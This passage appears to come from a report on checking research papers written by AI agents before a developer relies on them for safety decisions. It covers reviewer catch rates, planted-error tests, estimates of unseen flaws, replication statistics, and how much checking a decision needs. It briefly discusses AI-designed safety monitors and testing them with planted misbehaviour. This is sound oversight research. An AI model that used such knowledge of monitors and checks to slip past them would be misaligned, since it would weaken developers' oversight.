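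Reading everything is the most expensive in reviewers' time, and on its own it does not show how many errors remain. A random sample gives an estimate at a tenth of the cost, but only if the developer corrects for what the readers miss. The share of papers they call flawed is fd + (1 − f)r, so

f = (share called flawed − r) / (d − r)

If readers call 37 of 100 papers flawed, the developer can estimate how many actually are flawed only by knowing how often readers are right. For example, if they catch 64% of flawed papers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, about half of the papers are flawed.

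Planted errors can be used to measure how often reviewers catch flaws. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes secretly giving AI safety researchers faulty results to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. Its author now thinks the research plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might. A developer could run this kind of test more easily than an outside experimenter, because it could mix a few altered papers into its reviewers' normal work every week. The reviewers would know that some papers contain planted errors, but not which ones, and this might also keep them alert. However, reviewers would have to catch about 600 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99.5% of them.

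Reviewers' own reports contain another clue to what they miss. If several people read a paper and most of the problems come from only one reader each, there are probably many more that nobody raised. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applies a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

estimated total = problems raised + [(n − 1)/n] × a(a − 1) / [2(b + 1)]

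where n is the number of reviewers, a the number of problems that exactly one of them raised, and b the number that exactly two raised. If three reviewers raise nine problems, eight of them only once and one twice, the estimate is 9 + (2/3) × 56/4, or about 18. About half would remain unseen.

On 298 papers, one reviewer raised 20% of the issues that all of a paper's reviewers found, but only about 6% of the estimated total. A committee of three or four raised 18% of that total. These percentages cover issues of every kind, including matters of taste, so they are not detection rates for serious errors. A developer could use the formula behind the estimated total after removing every complaint that turned out to be unfounded or trivial. The formula needs no planted errors, but it only estimates what more reviewers of the same kind would raise, so it leaves out any problem that none of them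 could notice.

Repeating studies gives the strongest guarantee, because it does not depend on what a reader notices. If 5% of the papers would fail when repeated, the chance that 60 chosen at random would all succeed is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%, so 60 successes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. In general, no failures in n attempts puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This standard is demanding. If review stopped 90% of flawed papers, 9% of the papers it accepted might still fail, and 60 repeats from that set would all succeed only about once in 300 tries.

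The sample must be random and drawn only after the agents have finished their papers. The guarantee covers only the average paper in the set. If the developer bases its safety assessment on the ten most reassuring papers, it is choosing papers that are more likely than average to owe their results to luck or error. Sound results can also fail to repeat by chance. If 2% of them do, a perfect set of papers has only a 30% chance of 60 successful repeats, so somebody needs to investigate each failure before rejecting the whole set. A repeat also won't reveal a false assumption that it shares with the original.

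Random sampling is a poor way to check an assessment that relies on ten particular papers. To be 95% confident in all ten from a random sample alone, the developer would need nearly 600 successful repeats in a row. Repeating the ten papers themselves, preferably with people or agents who did not work on the originals, would take a small fraction of the effort and provide direct evidence about those results.

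### Matching the rule to the decision

How much checking a result needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let B be the benefit of acting on a sound result and C the loss from acting on a flawed one. Acting on a result is worthwhile on average if its chance of being flawed is below B/(B + C).

Ordinary review is enough for choosing what to study next. Suppose following up a sound idea saves a month of work and following up a flawed one wastes a week. B is then about four times C, and the developer should go ahead unless the idea has more than an 80% chance of being wrong. A residual error rate of 42% is therefore tolerable, and the follow-up study will expose many of the mistakes. Review also helps to pick the more promising ideas. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 58.5% of accepted papers belonged in the top 32%, compared with 32% under random selection. Boudreau finds review most reliable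 at removing unacceptable work, which is most of what a research team needs from it at this stage.

A new safeguard needs more checking, especially if it replaces an old one. If a developer adds an AI-designed monitor to its existing ones, a flawed design wastes money and may raise false alarms, but the old protection remains. In that case, review, a rerun of the code and a test with planted misbehaviour may be enough. If the developer switches off the old monitors because a paper reports that the new one is better, an error in that paper directly increases the risk, so independent researchers should repeat the result before the switch.

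Review at the measured rates is far from enough for deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe. If the loss from a wrong decision is a thousand times the benefit of a right one, the chance of being wrong has to be below about 0.1%. If half of a developer's papers are flawed before review, review would have to stop 99.9% of the flawed ones to reach this for a single paper, and the assessment depends on many. Repeating the key studies and testing their shared assumptions could reduce the risk much further than reading can. So could an argument that relies on fewer papers. If 9% of accepted papers are flawed, the chance that all the papers in the argument are sound is about 6% for thirty papers and 75% for three.
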